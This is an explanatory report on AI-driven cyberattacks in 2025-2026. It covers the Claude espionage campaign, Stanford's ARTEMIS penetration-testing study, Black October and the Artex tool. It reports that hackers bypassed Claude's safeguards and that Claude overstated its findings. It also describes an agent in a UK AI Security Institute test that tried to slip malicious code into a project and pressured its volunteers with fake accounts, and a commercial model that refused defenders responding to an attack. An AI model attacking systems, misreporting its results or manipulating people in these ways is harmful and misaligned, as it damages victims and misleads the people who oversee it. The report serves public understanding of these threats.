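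Other hackers leave almost all the work to AI agents. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) cites a Reuters report about a hacker who had agents attack more than 1,200 websites on their own on September 25, 2026. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in and about $4 per site attacked, so the hacker could afford to fail more than nine times out of ten.

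### Chinese hackers and Claude

*Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (The Wall Street Journal, November 13, 2025) reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to target roughly 30 companies and governments that September. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that 80% to 90% of the attack was automated and that people stepped in at only a handful of points. The hackers had bypassed the safeguards meant to stop Claude from taking part in such attacks.

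Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the company's own account of the attacks. A person chose a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and prepared an exploit, and then a person decided whether to use it. Once inside, Claude collected login details, worked out what each one gave access to, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved access to the most sensitive systems and made the final decision about what to steal. Nearly all the tools were ordinary penetration-testing programs that anyone can download.

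Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work". It said it had based this figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but it did not explain how it had measured the work. In its example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, which would put Claude's share of the time at about 96%. The 80% to 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate of Claude's share of the labour. Humans had a much larger share of the important decisions, because no attack would have started, or gone beyond reconnaissance, without a person's approval.

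The operators also had to check Claude's work. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results, reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. Klein told the Journal much the same, and the paper reported this main weakness along with the percentage. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had left out the technical detail others would need to check its account. It did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces an intruder leaves, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. Companies use these to search their records for the same intruder, and outside researchers use them to test claims about who was responsible. Anthropic told the Journal it was confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state,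 citing the infrastructure they used and other clues. A Chinese Embassy spokesman said that tracing cyberattacks was complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

Anthropic's report contains a partial answer to the complaint. The company said it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. That may have been enough for the victims, and investigators sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence private, but it doesn't help anyone who wasn't given the information.

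*Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) raised a commercial objection, arguing that the disclosure advertised Anthropic's lead because the hackers had chosen Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but it was also admitting that spies had used its product to steal from organizations like its customers. Companies do not always volunteer such news, as Google's silence about the Google+ bug showed. The Journal rightly attributed nearly every claim about the campaign to Anthropic. Its comments from Volexity and its mention of a Google report showed that other hackers were also turning to AI, but neither company confirmed this campaign.

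### Stanford's ARTEMIS experiment

Four weeks later, the Journal published *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans* (2025), about ARTEMIS, an AI system for penetration testing. Outsiders could check this story in much more detail than the earlier one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had compared ARTEMIS with ten professionals on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines that people were using at the time. Most earlier tests had used puzzles or copies of known flaws, which lack the clutter of a real network.

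ARTEMIS is a scaffold, which is software that gives a language model tools and organises its work. One model acts as supervisor, keeping a task list and notes. When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor starts another agent to investigate it and continues its other work, so several investigations can run at once, with a peak of eight. A separate module tries to remove duplicates and findings that can't be reproduced. When a session gets too long for the model to handle, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's working text and continues from the summary.

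The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten. Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect and exploit, plus points for severity, from 1 for an informative finding to 8 for a critical one. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploit points instead of gaining them. A critical flaw rated 5 for detection and 5 for exploitation would therefore earn 18 points if the tester exploited it and 12 if the tester only confirmed it.

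| Place | Tester | Submissions | Valid | Complexity points | Severity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best human | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |

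The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall with nine valid findings. Its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it was second on severity and third on complexity. But it was only about five points ahead of the next human, and Lin and colleagues said the groups were too small for a proper statistical test. The scaffold mattered, since GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals inside ARTEMIS but only two inside Codex. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, refused to do the test, although the same Claude model did not refuse inside ARTEMIS.

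#### What it cost

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run. The Journal compared that with the $2,000 to $2,500 a day that human testers typically charge. Over an eight-hour day, that version would cost $472, or 19% to 24% of the human rate.

The cost gap is smaller if the human is an employee. Lin and colleagues cited an average US salary of $125,034 for a penetration tester, or about $60 an hour, which is almost exactly what the better version of ARTEMIS cost. That version finished second. The $18 an hour in their abstract is for a different version, which used only GPT-5 and finished seventh, with nearly half of its submissions wrong.

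Each professional in the experiment received a flat $2,000, while ten hours of the better version of ARTEMIS cost about $590. That figure covers only what the researchers paid to use the models. It leaves out the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, and of the person from the university's IT department who monitored the network. A company that ran an agent on its own live systems would probably want people doing both jobs.

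#### What it missed

Two of the 11 submissions from the better version of ARTEMIS were false. In one kind of mistake, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the standard web code for a successful request, and reported that it had logged in. The site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor faults in the same software, and moved on. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising what to look for than carrying out the attack. That is still an important weakness, because knowing what to look for is a large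 part of a penetration tester's job.

Working without a screen sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface, but none found the same flaw in an older server because their browsers would not load its outdated page. ARTEMIS got in with a text command that bypassed this block.

The headline "Dangerously Close to Beating Humans" is fair to the ranking, if a little cautious, since ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten humans it faced. "Dangerously" is harder to justify from this experiment. The IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity they would normally have blocked, so it measured how well ARTEMIS could find flaws, not whether it could get past people trying to stop it. The professionals also had ten hours for a job that usually takes a week or two. The headline has held up well as a guide to where things were going. The models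 in the experiment date from 2025, and by October 2026 Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, was telling Forlini that AI hacking tools had "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so. Lin and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### Black October

In October 2026 McMillan reported on a wave of attacks that security experts were calling Black October. InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site that translates foreign journalism, published his story on October 25 as The Wall Street Journal's *Хакеры вышли на новый уровень. Теперь остановить их практически невозможно* (2026), which roughly means "Hackers have reached a new level and are now almost impossible to stop." InoSMI also gave the page a second, milder title, so neither title is a reliable guide to the Journal's original headline. The names and figures in the story are more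 dependable, and other reporters covered several of the same events.

McMillan began with Colin Parsons, the founder of a startup. Hackers started attacking him at 11 p.m. on a Friday, and by morning he had about 50 emails, each for another payment of a few dollars for services from Anthropic and OpenAI. The payments totaled $449. The thieves had used login credentials that Parsons kept with OpenCode, a site for programming with AI. When he looked for help in OpenCode's support channel, nonsense messages arriving every two seconds soon buried his own.

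The hackers were stealing access to AI, which costs money and which other hackers can use. McMillan reported that nobody knew exactly which tools they had used on Parsons. The evidence that AI was involved came from OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raad, who described a non-stop AI attack on the company's systems. OpenCode said the attack affected 1.4% of its users, Forlini reported, and that some lost as much as $1,700. Parsons's loss makes a good opening because it is easy to picture, but it was far from the most serious event of the month.

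#### The flaw in PHP

A much larger danger came from two flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Researchers found the flaws, which were about ten years old, with the help of AI models. McMillan reported that they could let attackers take over up to 70% of the world's websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that an estimated 70% of websites use PHP, so McMillan's figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast of actual attacks.

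The National Security Agency and the FBI advised companies that could not install the fix immediately to take their websites offline. Government sites in Canada, Belgium, France and the Netherlands did so. Amazon reported that hackers were already trying to use the flaws, and Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) put the delay before such attempts at hours. That speed was not new, since Immunity had taken two hours in 2008 to write an exploit for the Windows flaw that McMillan covered at IDG. AI instead increased the rate at which flaws that needed fixing were found.

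#### Artex

McMillan also described Artex, a Chinese program that uses AI to automate breaking into networks. Like Stanford's ARTEMIS, it is an open-source penetration-testing agent, so anyone can copy and change its code. Microsoft said attackers in several parts of the world were using Artex to speed up attacks on hundreds of companies. Earlier in October, hackers had used it to steal the data of about 68,000 people from South Korean banks.

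Artex's author withdrew it on October 8. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the FBI later warned that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, and one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for someone else. Lin and colleagues had considered this kind of risk before they released ARTEMIS's code. They argued that similar tools were already available and easy to build, so one more would add little danger, while defenders who could not afford professionals would gain a lot. Artex does not refute their argument, but it shows that developers cannot recall such a tool once they publish it.

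#### How common AI had become

The broadest claim in McMillan's story came from a survey of people who investigate attacks. Sherri Davidoff, founder of the consultancy LMG Security, asks her colleagues every three months what methods they see in real cases. Almost none of them had noticed signs of AI a year earlier, but by the latest quarter they were seeing them routinely. McMillan did not say how many people responded. Investigators who have been reading about AI attacks are also more likely to look for them, but they would have to be looking much harder to explain a change that large.

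Researchers at the security company Sophos got into the systems of Aurora, a Russian-speaking gang, and watched it change over about a year. At first the hackers used AI to build their tools. Later they had it search the networks they had broken into for ways to reach more accounts. They also moved from commercial models such as Anthropic's to open ones such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This matters for defence because Anthropic could ban the Chinese spies' accounts once it noticed them, but no company can ban someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computers. Aurora was not doing that yet, and reached its models through Cursor, a commercial programming service, for $200 a month.

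A public count is consistent with Davidoff's survey. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks in which hackers used AI or probably did, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. Cases in which AI did some of the attacking itself grew even faster, from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, or 45% of that year's total. In most of the 289 cases, though, AI only assisted a person, and it ran the attack on its own in 25.

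The site's compilers warn that they count reports, not attacks. Journalists and security companies became much more interested in AI hacking over the same period, and two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the cases. Some of the rise must come from the extra attention. That attention is less likely to explain why AI went from writing emails to breaking into networks, since a successful attack by an AI agent would have been big news in 2024.

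#### Whether defenders can keep up

Steven Adair, Volexity's president, told McMillan he expected companies to disclose a huge number of breaches in the following weeks and months. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defence had not sped up, but that this imbalance could be temporary. He thought AI might one day automatically install urgent fixes without interrupting a website.

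Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) had made a related point in May about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 of them in the Firefox browser, so attackers will never be able to use them. The supply of old flaws in a program is limited, so each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find. This works best for software like Firefox, which one organisation maintains and can update on most people's computers, but PHP runs on millions of sites, and each owner has to install the fix. On October 26 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws, and gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with them.

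Safeguards can also block defenders, and any strict enough to stop every attacker would block many of them. In July, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff first asked a commercial model for help, but it refused because the request looked like hacking. Forlini reported that they then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to help fight off the attack.

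Some of the other incidents that came to light that month had no hacker behind them, so better patching would not have prevented them. In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project, then used fake accounts to press the project's volunteers to accept it. The volunteers refused. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, told Lake that many such incidents could easily be avoided by testing AI on computers with no internet connection. The institute has since said it will test this way until it has stronger controls.
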